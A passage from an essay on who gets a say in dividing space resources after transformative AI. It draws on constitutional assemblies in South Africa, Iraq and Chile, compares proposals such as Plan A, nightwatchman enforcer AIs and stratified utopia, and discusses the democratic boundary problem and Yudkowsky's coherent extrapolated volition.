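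Conveners also tend to invite groups they are comfortable with. Guatemala's civil society assembly was broadly representative but did not include the landowners' association, which then helped block the peace agreement. For the Syrian talks, the United Nations set up a women's advisory board but barred members of political parties from applying, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *Who Negotiates Peace?*. Such a rule can fill a group's reserved seats while excluding the members who most want to discuss how to share power.

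### Sufficient consensus in South Africa

In 1993, 26 delegations met near Johannesburg to negotiate the end of white minority rule. They made decisions by "sufficient consensus", which meant enough agreement for the process to move forward. In practice, this required the agreement of the African National Congress and the governing National Party, but usually not of the other delegations.

The rule let two delegations override the other 24, but one vote per delegation would not have been fairer, because several delegations represented "homeland" governments that apartheid had created, and nobody knew how many voters supported them. In the April 1994 election, the ANC and the National Party together won about 83 per cent of the vote. The rule's unwritten weighting was therefore roughly right, although the two parties had applied it before any election confirmed their support.

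The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose supporters were mostly Zulu, walked out of the talks in 1993 after the chair declared sufficient consensus on an election date that the party opposed. A court refused to overturn the ruling. Supporters of Inkatha and the ANC had already been killing each other for years, and an election boycott might have made the violence much worse. Inkatha agreed to take part only a week before the election, after winning concessions, and officials had to add it to the printed ballots with stickers. It won about 10 per cent of the national vote.

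The agreement of 1993 also set 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect. The ANC held nearly two-thirds of the seats in the elected assembly that wrote that constitution. The new Constitutional Court refused to certify the first text in 1996, and the assembly amended it. The National Party had lost control of the state by then, but the limits it had negotiated still held. So a convener's limits can outlast the convener's power if someone else is willing and able to enforce them. The ANC also had reasons of its own to comply, because it had agreed to the principles and wanted investors and the white minority to trust the new order.

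### A late invitation in Iraq

Most Sunni Arabs in Iraq did not vote in the January 2005 election, some in protest at the American occupation and others for fear of violence. Only 17 of the 275 members of the resulting parliament were Sunni Arabs, as were two of the 55 members of its first constitutional committee. Under American pressure, the committee added 15 more Sunni Arabs that summer. Gunmen murdered one of them and an adviser in July.

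The newcomers had seats for only a few weeks. As the August deadline approached, Shia and Kurdish leaders settled the main disputes in private meetings, and most of the Sunni negotiators rejected the result. The interim law allowed a six-month extension, but the American government wanted the text on time. In Paffenholz's cases, too, a much smaller group made the decisions despite broad formal membership.

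The draft then went to a referendum and would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces rejected it. Less than two weeks before the vote, parliament decided that this meant two-thirds of registered voters, which would have made rejection nearly impossible. It reversed the decision after the United Nations objected.

| Province | Votes against |
|---|---|
| Anbar | 97% |
| Salah ad-Din | 82% |
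| Nineveh | 55% |

About 79 per cent of voters nationwide approved the constitution. It would have failed if another 12 per cent of Nineveh's voters had opposed it. One Sunni party had switched to supporting it a few days before the vote in return for a promise that the next parliament would consider amendments, but that parliament never passed any. The insurgency was already under way, so the constitution can't have started it. But the vote did not end the conflict, and in 2006 the country slid into a sectarian civil war.

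### A broad convention in Chile

After mass protests in 2019, Chile's parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace a constitution that dated from the military dictatorship. In 2020, 78 per cent voted for a new one. The convention that wrote it had 155 elected members, split as evenly as possible between men and women, with 17 seats reserved for ten indigenous peoples. Congress had drawn up the list of peoples and refused to reserve a seat for Afro-Chileans.

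Every article needed a two-thirds vote of the convention, a rule meant to force compromise between left and right. But the main right-wing list won only 37 seats, less than a quarter, so the other members could pass articles without it. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) argues that liberal democracy is most likely to improve when several political forces have to cooperate in drafting the constitution. By that standard, a convention with a wide range of members can still be too narrow if it can pass articles without the votes of a major camp.

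In September 2022, about 62 per cent of Chilean voters rejected the draft constitution. Voting was compulsory in the referendum, and turnout was about 86 per cent. It had been voluntary in the election for the convention, when little more than 40 per cent took part, so many of the people who voted on the draft had not helped choose the delegates who wrote it. In Araucanía, a region with a large indigenous population, nearly three-quarters of voters rejected the draft, so the delegates in the reserved seats may not have spoken for most of the people they represented.

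Voters also had reason to expect another attempt, because politicians on both sides had promised to continue the reform. In the second attempt, right-wing parties held more than three-fifths of the elected council, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected its draft in 2023. Each assembly wrote for its own majority, and voters kept the old constitution both times, although most had wanted to replace it.

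### A convener with advanced AI

The conveners who lost control of their assemblies depended on other people. Louis XVI called the Estates General because he needed money, and he could not trust his troops when the assembly defied him. The Continental Congress had no means of forcing the states to obey. Elster remarks elsewhere that constituent assemblies, once they exist, believe they are omnipotent, but they can act on this belief only if soldiers, officials and taxpayers cooperate.

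A government or company that controlled advanced AI might not need those people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and produce the wealth a state now collects in taxes, the convener could dismiss an assembly that broke its instructions and select another. The original list of claimants might then last as long as the convener wanted. This is an inference from why earlier conveners failed, and none of these cases tests it.

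The inference would fail if the AI systems did not reliably obey the convener, or if delegates and rival powers had comparable systems. Several conveners who disagreed would also be easier to resist, as the Allies were in West Germany. A convener without rivals could use its position well, for instance by guaranteeing small value systems a share that no later majority could take away. South Africa's Constitutional Court gave such a guarantee, but it depended on others to carry out its rulings. Nobody could make an unchallenged convener keep its promise, so claimants would need to settle who controls the AI systems while they still had bargaining power.

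## Proposals for dividing space resources after transformative AI

Several recent proposals describe how people could divide or govern space once AI makes it possible to settle other stars. None has legal force, but a convener who needed a draft quickly might start from one of them. Each already contains some answer to who takes part, what they may choose, in what order they choose, and what happens if they don't agree.

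The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, describes in its year-by-year scenario *AI 2040* (2026). Writers at Forethought have suggested putting an enforcement system on every space probe, making deals before anyone knows who will be powerful, and jointly funding goods that nearly everyone values. Forethought's William MacAskill also recommends aiming for a good intermediate state, which he calls viatopia, instead of a final division. Stratified utopia, described in an online essay, would give nearby resources to people with ordinary aims and distant ones to those with more unusual aims.

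| Proposal | Claimants | Menu | Order | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and China set the rules, then everyone gets a claim | Private ownership within universal rights | AI deal first, space around 2040 | A race between the two countries |
| Enforcer on every probe | Whoever may vote on the enforcer's code | Anything the code does not ban | Code before launch | Each colony governs itself |
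| Early deals | Whoever signs | Fixed shares, insurance and wagers | Before anyone pulls ahead | One side takes nearly everything |
| Moral public goods | People with resources of their own | Goods that nearly everyone values | Ownership first, joint funding second | Everyone spends on private projects |
| Viatopia | Not specified | As many futures as possible | Good conditions before a final choice | Markets and rivalry between states decide |
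| Stratified utopia | Two types of values | Near and distant resources | Both at once | An equal split of each |

### Plan A and the sale of galaxies

The AI Futures Project presents its Plan A scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's AI data centres and raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same pace.

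Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries would eventually join as observers with little or no vote. They would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander calls including them "a nice gesture", because he thinks no other country could do much with AI on its own.

The AI Futures Project moved its plans for space out of the main text and into an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the group worried that discussing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. School administrators in Springdale kept complaints to themselves for a similar reason, but anyone can still read the project's plans.

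Critics who have discussed the epilogue and supplement online describe four main features:

- Everyone receives a claim to space resources and may sell it, perhaps after a waiting period.
- The resources might become available in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on.
- A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically.
- Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply everywhere.

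One of these critics would prefer Plan A to most other futures but objects that it would create a permanent underclass. People who care little about distant galaxies would sell their claims to the rich, so space would be divided according to how wealth was distributed when AI arrived. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and in the far future, people with more energy may be able to live longer.

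*If Stars Were Given Out Today* estimates how many of the Milky Way's stars people would get if their present wealth determined their share. An equal division would give everyone about 12.5 stars.

| Net worth in dollars | Share of population | Share of wealth | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 30 |
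| More than 1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 400 |

More than four-fifths of people are in the two poorer groups, which would do much better under an equal division. Plan A starts with roughly equal shares, so sales would determine how close its result comes to the one in the table.

How many of the claims the millionaires could buy depends on the price. One reader of the scenario doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy most people's claims. If all the claims together were worth as much as everything else people own, the millionaires' entire wealth would buy less than half of them. If the claims sold for a tenth of that, the millionaires could buy them all with about a fifth of their wealth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for shares in national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, because they were struggling with hyperinflation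 and knew little about share markets. A few insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

The critic points out that whether galaxies can be traded is a design choice. The law already forbids people to sell their organs and, in many cases, their pension rights, and a charter could also forbid them to sell, pledge or lease their galaxies. But such a ban would also block exchanges that benefit both sides, including the trades between value systems that make a division attractive.

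Another remedy is to release resources in stages, so that people could correct a bad first round before the next one. On the schedule above, 70 per cent of the resources would remain unallocated after a thousand years. The critic suggests staging by distance, with everything within 1,000 light years divided now and each further shell left to a later competition or civic process. But later rounds help only if the winners of the first cannot control them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes the same weakness in temporary treaties, where the new terms favour whoever has become stronger and the parties may race for a better position before the old terms expire.

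A different problem with the share for altruists is that somebody has to decide who qualifies. Hedonists might reward people who funded research on happiness, while preservationists might reward people who protected forests. The critic also expects most people to respond to the prospect of permanent inequality by accumulating wealth rather than by acting altruistically to earn a share.

The universal rights limit which options are available, so their wording could matter a great deal. If "torture" came to include severe pain in wild animals, for example, preservationists might not be allowed to let wildlife spread to new planets. According to the supplement, working out the rights' exact limits may take a lot of thought by advanced AI. One of the scenario's authors has said in an online discussion that people should mostly hand such problems over to AI systems by then. In that case, whoever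 chooses those systems' starting values would influence the answer.

Plan A's method of weighing countries' opinions is also controversial. Under its rules for AI development, a training method counts as unsafe if a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" generally agree that it is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements should restrain the strong, and that this rule only lets them use their strength with better information. The rule does not cover space, but applying it there would let the United States and China define everyone's rights.

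Tradability probably affects the final division more than any other term of Plan A, because free sale could turn a nearly equal distribution into one that follows wealth. The reward for altruism moves only a tenth of the resources, and staged release mainly postpones decisions.

### An enforcer on every probe

Property rights in other galaxies mean little unless somebody enforces them. The AI Futures Project's supplement suggests that every colonising probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea.

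Enforcement would have to be local, because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy. It would also have to prevent crimes instead of punishing them, since some could be irreversible. If physics allows someone to trigger a vacuum collapse that spreads at the speed of light, one reckless colony could destroy every other colony within its reach. The nightwatchman would therefore remain stronger than anyone else in its star system, watch large factories and computers, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Its code would protect property, forbid acts that could destroy the universe, and forbid the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale.

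The nightwatchman could also make more trades possible. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy and agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. They could prevent this by asking their nightwatchmen to enforce the contract.

Whoever writes the code decides what is forbidden around every inhabited star. Forethought wants the code to be narrow, but people disagree about what even a narrow code would forbid. Deep ecologists might want to fill planets with wildlife, while animal welfarists would regard this as the astronomical suffering that the code prohibits. The code's definition of suffering would settle their dispute before either group began settling space.

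How hard the code is to change matters even more. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen everywhere could adopt a new prohibition if everyone votes for it, but leaves the voting rule open. If changes needed unanimous consent, the first code would become a nearly permanent default, and whoever wrote it would hold most of the power. If a simple majority were enough, 51 per cent of voters could forbid what the rest value most.

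Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, a ban on galaxies full of blissful minds might give most voters only mild satisfaction while depriving hedonists of nearly everything they hoped for. Bans can also change what people want. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to show that agreement can result from pressure. It also suggests that a majority could eventually eliminate a claimant without formally expelling it.

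Forethought recognises that a code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, while people with bad intentions could evade a code that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Identical nightwatchmen might share a single flaw, but many different designs would increase the chance that at least one failed. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but colonies could then create as much suffering as they liked.

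### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

The essay on early agreements considers bargains that depend on neither side knowing how things will turn out. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, two countries may agree to share space while each still fears that the other will take everything.

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so rising from 10 to 100 is as good as rising from 100 to 1,000. For each country, an even chance of 10,000 or 1 is therefore only as good as a guaranteed 100, and a guaranteed 5,000 is far better.

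More generally, a country whose chance of winning is *p* will accept any share above 10,000<sup>*p*</sup>. The table gives the smallest share each side would accept.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |

Both sides prefer an even split to the race unless one has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. At even odds, they also both prefer any other split that gives each more than 100 units. A country that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer might therefore keep almost 9,900 units, so the power to propose is valuable even when both sides badly want a deal. The gains from a deal would disappear if both governments' negotiators valued every unit equally, as total utilitarians do.

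No higher authority could hold two great powers to a deal dividing space resources. Forethought suggests that they might grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the agreement, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences so that both countries remained vulnerable, is a partial precedent. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of such measures could work, but is fairly unsure.

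Individuals could also make early deals. Beth might agree to pay Bill if space resources become private property by 2060, and Bill might agree to pay Beth if they don't. Bill values additional galaxies more than Beth does, so the deal gives him more money if he can buy them and gives her some protection if nobody can. Which deals are practical depends on how the resources later become available. If governments auction stars, people can stake money they already have. If every citizen receives a "star credit", people would have to promise income they don't yet own, and courts in most common-law countries would generally refuse to enforce that promise.

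People could bet on moral questions. Suppose Ava values resources more if there are objective moral truths, while Ben values resources equally either way. They could agree that Ben pays Ava if a future AI system concludes that such truths exist, and that she pays him if it concludes they don't. Forethought notes that they would have to negotiate which system to use and how to word the question. Someone who knew how different systems tended to answer could win the bet by choosing the system.

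### When a voluntary deal hurts somebody else

Forethought's basic case for allowing these agreements is that all the parties improve their prospects by their own standards "and nobody else is hurt". Whether this is true of the deal between the United States and China depends on what would happen without it. If one of the two would otherwise take everything, the rest of the world gets nothing with or without the deal. The rest of the world may even benefit from the deal, because two rival systems leave more room for trade and comparison than one.

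The example's most important assumption is that one side will certainly dominate. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that neither does, in which case all countries share space and a third goes to the rest of the world. Without a deal, the rest of the world can then expect about 333 of the 10,000 units on average. If the two powers divide everything between themselves, it gets none. A deal that looks harmless compared with conquest can therefore take much from outsiders who might otherwise have been included later.

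A deal can also harm people who would never have owned the resources. Imagine that traditionalists own ten galaxies they have no plans to use and sell them to hedonists, who fill them with blissful minds. Both groups gain, but preservationists, who wanted the galaxies left wild, lose out. If they had been part of the negotiation and had resources of their own, they might have outbid the hedonists. People with moral views about the whole universe can be worse off by their own standards whenever somebody else changes a part of it.

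The future inhabitants of space take no part in any early deal to divide it. Some critics of Plan A worry that an agreement could give a dictator a permanent share of space, and power over far more people than have ever lived. Honoring the agreement would then mean leaving those people under rulers they did not help choose.

Outsiders can also benefit. If Ava's bet gives her more resources to act on a moral view when it proves correct, everyone who shares that view gains without having staked anything. So a bet can help or harm absent claimants, and we can infer little about which from the parties' consent.

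Forethought suggests several safeguards, such as testing whether people understand what they are signing, cancelling deals that were clearly unwise at the time, and barring anyone from staking more than 10 per cent of their future claim. Most of these protect the parties from their own mistakes. The most useful one for outsiders would restrict how owners use their resources, to prevent what others see as major harms or wrongs. But preservationists may see any settlement of a wild galaxy as a major wrong, so someone would still have to decide whose objections count.

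### Goods that nearly everyone wants

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) looks for deals that could include everyone. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, even though all would gain if they paid together.

In one thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something everyone values. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as consensium and doesn't care about other people's simulations. If they act separately, each person fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which gives them a value of 1. If they all agree to produce consensium instead, each person values all million galaxies at a thousandth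 each, for a total of 1,000.

A second example divides $100 trillion between basic goods, simulations and consensium. Each person's wellbeing is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*, where *x* is their spending on basic goods, *y* is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on consensium. The first three rows of the table are Forethought's, and the last row applies the same formula to fewer people.

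| Who shares the money | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly all | $0 |
| 10 billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| 4 billion people with coordination | $1.6 trillion | $98.4 trillion | $0 |

When 10 billion people each contribute a dollar, each gets consensium worth 0.05, twice what a dollar of simulations is worth to them. With 4 billion people, each gets only 0.02, so they all prefer simulations. The switch happens at 5 billion. In this example, excluding enough people from power ends spending on the common good rather than just reducing it, which makes the number of claimants the most important precondition.

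The examples assume that each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. Forethought says the conclusion holds for most of the other preferences it tried, but not all. For instance, people who always spend a fixed fraction of their income on moral causes would not spend more just because joint funding made each dollar go further. Some philosophers think that a person who chooses consensium gains evidence that similar people elsewhere in the universe will choose it too. If so, even a dictator might have a reason to fund it, and the number of people who share power on Earth would matter less.

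The proposal also needs a good that nearly everyone values, and there may not be one. Forethought points out elsewhere that people now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can provide much more specific things, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look very different from one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. Even a widely shared aim might not be a good one.

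Even if most people want a common good, each would prefer that others fund it. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but then a minority may have to fund things it does not want while its own causes get nothing. Suppose 100,000 of the million galaxy owners are preservationists who want their galaxies left wild. A compulsory scheme would take those galaxies from them. Exempting them would lower everyone else's score only from 1,000 to 900, which seems a small loss in exchange for their consent. But anyone could then escape the tax by pretending to be a preservationist. Forethought notes that with advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the common good.

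### Waiting for a better time to choose

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) argues against choosing a final plan for the future now. Viatopia means a state of society from which people are likely to reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help. He suggests that such a society would have material abundance, advanced technology, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and structure its debates so that better arguments win over time.

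These goods are useful for most plans, but more useful for some than for others. Advanced technology helps hedonists who want to convert galaxies far more than preservationists who want to leave them alone. Someone also has to judge which arguments are better, or at least design the debates in which people judge them.

The result depends most on what happens to space before it is divided. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. Keeping the future open therefore requires somebody to stop early grabs. An interim ban on using distant galaxies would give preservationists a reason to prolong the debate. MacAskill also wants the institutions of viatopia to be stable enough that they are hard to overturn, which would make their first designers' choices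 hard to correct.

### Near and distant resources

Stratified utopia proposes a specific division, similar to Forethought's two-group example but with many layers. People who want familiar lives would have Earth and its surroundings. Societies would become stranger further out, beginning with people with customised bodies, then minds in computer simulations, and finally matter arranged purely to maximise some abstract value.

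A worked example shows why this might appeal to both sides. People with ordinary values care 100 times as much about nearby resources as distant ones, and the reverse is true for people with unusual values. Both sides score 50.5 if they split everything equally, and 100 if each takes only the resources it cares about most. The Nash solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both choose the second division when an equal split is the default.

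The most important assumption is that everyone with unusual values can share the distant galaxies. If a third group of equal weight wanted those galaxies left untouched, an even compromise would reduce the first group's score from 100 to about 50. The proposer replies that most human values are compatible in practice, but admits having no good answer for someone who objects to any suffering on Earth. Some disputes over nearby places, such as the one over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, are just as hard to settle. The proposer gives the whole arrangement only about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

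In one version, "firewalls" would stop people in the inner regions from learning about the outer ones. This would be an extreme form of the power Lukes describes, because people could not ask for a life they did not know existed. The proposer suggests moving people to an outer region when they die, if they would approve after reflection. But someone else would have to predict whether they would approve, and they could not object to the prediction while alive.

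The two kinds of values could be divided by time instead of distance. Ordinary values might prevail everywhere for a million years and unusual ones afterwards. The proposer prefers distance because a division by time would eventually take even Earth away from people who want to keep it as it is.

### Whether property rights will survive

Several of these proposals assume that people will still own things after superintelligent AI arrives. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mocks the idea of shareholders becoming "galactic landlords" and argues that AI will sweep away all existing structures. If so, we could not use people's shares and savings today to predict who will control a galaxy.

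A reply in *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that property rights may not survive but defends planning for the possibility that they will. If AI systems don't do what people want, nobody gets anything. If developers build AI that serves humanity's real interests, it might redistribute all wealth, but most current research doesn't aim to build such AI, and companies have little reason to change course. The reply considers it quite possible that AI systems will just follow their developers' written instructions. Existing laws and contracts could then still matter if those instructions included respecting them.

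*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that well-aligned superintelligences rule like benevolent gods and remove inequalities, either immediately or after giving the rich a generation or two to enjoy their status. That would make Plan A's sales irrelevant, but whoever wrote the AI systems' instructions would still have had agenda power, because they would have decided whose interests the systems should serve.

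Property rights could also fail because later generations think the original distribution was unfair. If a few people bought most galaxies for almost nothing, a government a thousand years later might cancel the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. Buyers who want their claims to last may therefore do better to pay a price that the sellers' descendants could accept.

### The governments and companies that already meet

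No forum is known to be negotiating the division of space. But governments and companies have begun to meet about advanced AI, and anyone who convened such a negotiation in a hurry might invite the same participants. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.

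Neither list was drawn up for dividing space resources. Governments might reasonably invite two military powers to discuss dangerous AI, or six developers to discuss safety checks, without thinking that these participants represent humanity's views on wilderness, happiness or animal suffering. If talks on space grew out of either forum, other claimants would first have to persuade the existing members to admit them.

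Some countries could bargain for a say in how space resources are divided because they can withhold a necessary part of the AI supply chain. Plan A depends on controlling a small number of chip designers and factories, including TSMC in Taiwan, and Alexander expects governments outside the United States and China to cooperate because the two powers keep them "on very short leashes". Forethought suggests that democracies other than the United States strengthen their role in making chips so that no single country can dominate.

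## Who decides who may take part

If the members of an existing forum decide whom to admit to talks on space, one can still ask who chose those members and what entitled that person to choose. Pressing the question further back leads to a regress argument with four premises:

1. Every procedure for a collective decision needs a list of claimants.
2. Different lists can lead to different results.
3. The list has to come from some person or rule.
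4. Choosing that person or rule is another collective decision, which needs a list of its own.

If all four are true, no procedure can produce its own starting list, and whoever supplies the list has a power that the procedure cannot remove.

The first premise also applies to an open meeting, because "whoever comes" is itself an admission rule. It favours people who hear about the meeting and can afford the journey, and it leaves out animals and people not yet born.

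The second premise fails when every possible claimant wants the same thing, and it can also fail when they disagree. If five claimants want to settle 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the galaxies and the median decides, excluding the lowest and the highest leaves the result at 50 per cent. A gatekeeper can't know that a claimant would have made no difference without knowing what that claimant wants, so anyone who defends an exclusion on this ground should first let all applicants state their preferences.

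The third premise leaves out lists of participants that nobody chose. Most democracies grew out of states that already ruled a definite population, whose members demanded a say over the government that coerced them. Each democracy's list needed only to include more of the government's subjects than the previous list had. This reply doesn't help much with space, because nobody governs other galaxies yet.

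The conclusion also overstates the power of whoever writes the first list, since the people on it may later add others. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. Women, who had no vote in either referendum, had to wait until 1971, when the men voted in favour by a similar margin. If a charter allocated every galaxy at once, there would be no time for such a correction.

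### The boundary problem

Political theorists encounter the fourth premise in the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the people that a democracy is supposed to consult. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. A unionist might want the whole United Kingdom to vote on a peace treaty, while a nationalist might reject that electorate as gerrymandered. Both could be sincere democrats. Holding a referendum on who should vote would only raise the same question about that referendum.

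Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about its own boundaries. Arrhenius replies that Whelan needs to prove, but only assumes, that a vote must decide who is entitled to vote. Democrats can use argument to work out who should have a say, just as utilitarians work out what wellbeing is without using the principle of maximising it.

This is a good answer to the claim that the regress is logically inescapable. There may be a correct list even if no vote has established it. But people disagree about which theory would produce it, and somebody has to apply the theory to hard cases. Whoever does so has the power at issue in the regress argument, whether or not they get the list right.

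Arrhenius points out that the regress of prior decisions need not lead to a vote of everyone in the world, because nothing makes the group larger at each step back. He does suggest that everyone should ideally vote on what counts as being affected by a decision, but he accepts that holding such a vote is impossible in practice.

### Everyone affected or everyone coerced

According to the all-affected principle, people should have influence over the decisions that affect them. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. The whole city lay within 40 kilometres of the plant, but Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the choice of site.

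Being affected by a decision need not entitle someone to vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that when four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that influence can take many forms, and that the woman should have a veto while the suitors may plead their case. Organisers of a charter could let some groups speak or propose options without giving them a vote.

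In 2007, Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle and concluded that virtually everyone in the world, and perhaps everyone in all possible future worlds, should be able to vote on any proposal. He reasoned that a decision's effects depend on which options reached the ballot as well as which one wins. A vote between two motorway routes, for instance, affects people who would have preferred a railway. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of the electorate.

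Arrhenius avoids this result by counting only what people have at stake in the choice at hand. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to group X and −10 to group Y, and the other is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Y has 10 units at stake, the difference between −10 and 0, so it belongs on the list whichever policy wins.

Including only those with a stake in the options keeps the list of participants shorter, but it also lets whoever chooses the options control who takes part. Suppose strict preservationists think every use of a galaxy is equally bad. They have no stake in a vote between using it for bliss and settling it, so they get no say. They would qualify if leaving the galaxy wild were an option, but they can't propose that option because they are excluded.

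It is also unclear what should count as a stake. Arrhenius holds that a person's disgust at someone else's choice of books should give them no power over that choice, even if the disgust seriously reduces their wellbeing. A preservationist's objection to settling a galaxy a billion light years away may be similar, in which case hardly anyone alive has a stake in distant galaxies. If such objections do count, people can acquire a stake in anything just by caring about it.

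Arash Abizadeh proposed a narrower principle in 2008, under which everyone subject to a state's coercion should have a say in it. But a state also coerces the people it keeps out at its border, so he concluded that foreigners should share control over the border. Arrhenius adds that anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws would be liable to prosecution, so in one natural sense everybody is already subject to those laws. Applied to space, the coercion principle would favour people who don't exist yet, because most of those who would live under a charter for distant galaxies have not been born and many living people will never leave Earth.

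### Rules that would survive their own vote

Another response to the fourth premise is to look for a rule that people would keep if they used it to vote on whether to replace it. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study groups that must repeatedly decide between the status quo and some change. A voting rule is the number of votes, *s*, that a change needs. Members do not yet know which changes will come up, but they know how likely each member is to favour one. A rule is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than *s* members prefer the alternative.

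If a group has an odd number of members who are all equally likely to favour change, simple majority rule is the only self-stable rule, even if they are all very conservative. However a vote divides the group, each member is more likely to be in the larger camp than the smaller one, so each wants the larger camp to win.

Groups whose members differ may have no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, members 1, 2 and 3 each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, member 4 has a 3/8 chance, and member 5 has a 3/16 chance. The first three want a change to require two votes, member 4 wants three, and member 5 wants four.

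| Votes needed now | New rule that would win | Members who prefer the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 votes | All five |
| 2 | 3 votes | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 2 votes | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 votes | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 4 votes | All five |

Groups can solve this problem by using a separate rule for changing the rule. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity. In California, by contrast, school bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55 per cent with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which was below both the old threshold and the new one.

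A stricter test requires a rule to select itself whenever the group uses it to choose among rules. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that only dictatorships pass this test if preferences are varied enough.

A group might use self-stability to settle on a voting rule without an endless series of earlier votes, but this leaves open who should belong to the group. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that their model takes the population of voters as fixed. One could apply the same test to lists of claimants, but the lists that pass may be very unfair. Suppose five claimants share a stock of galaxies equally, a majority can expel members, and everyone votes for whatever immediately increases their share. Three of them expel the other two, and then two of the three expel the third. The last two form a self-stable list, because any further expulsion needs both their votes and neither gains by admitting anyone.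 Requiring unanimity for expulsions would have kept all five in, but it would also protect two claimants who had shut out the other three from the start.

### All living humans

People can also agree without a procedure if one answer stands out. Two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar city may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points. "One person, one share" might be a focal point for dividing space.

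The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this idea to defend the list of people included in his 2004 proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act on the wishes they shared. It would consult all living humans and nobody else.

Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who want to add animals:

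- They could be wrong that this is a good idea. If they are right, better-informed humans will want to protect animals anyway.
- They may care about animals' welfare but dislike what the animals' own extrapolated wishes would turn out to be.
- Other people may think it unfair to build in protection for animals from the start. Those who want it should have to spend some of their own influence on it, as they would in a parliament.

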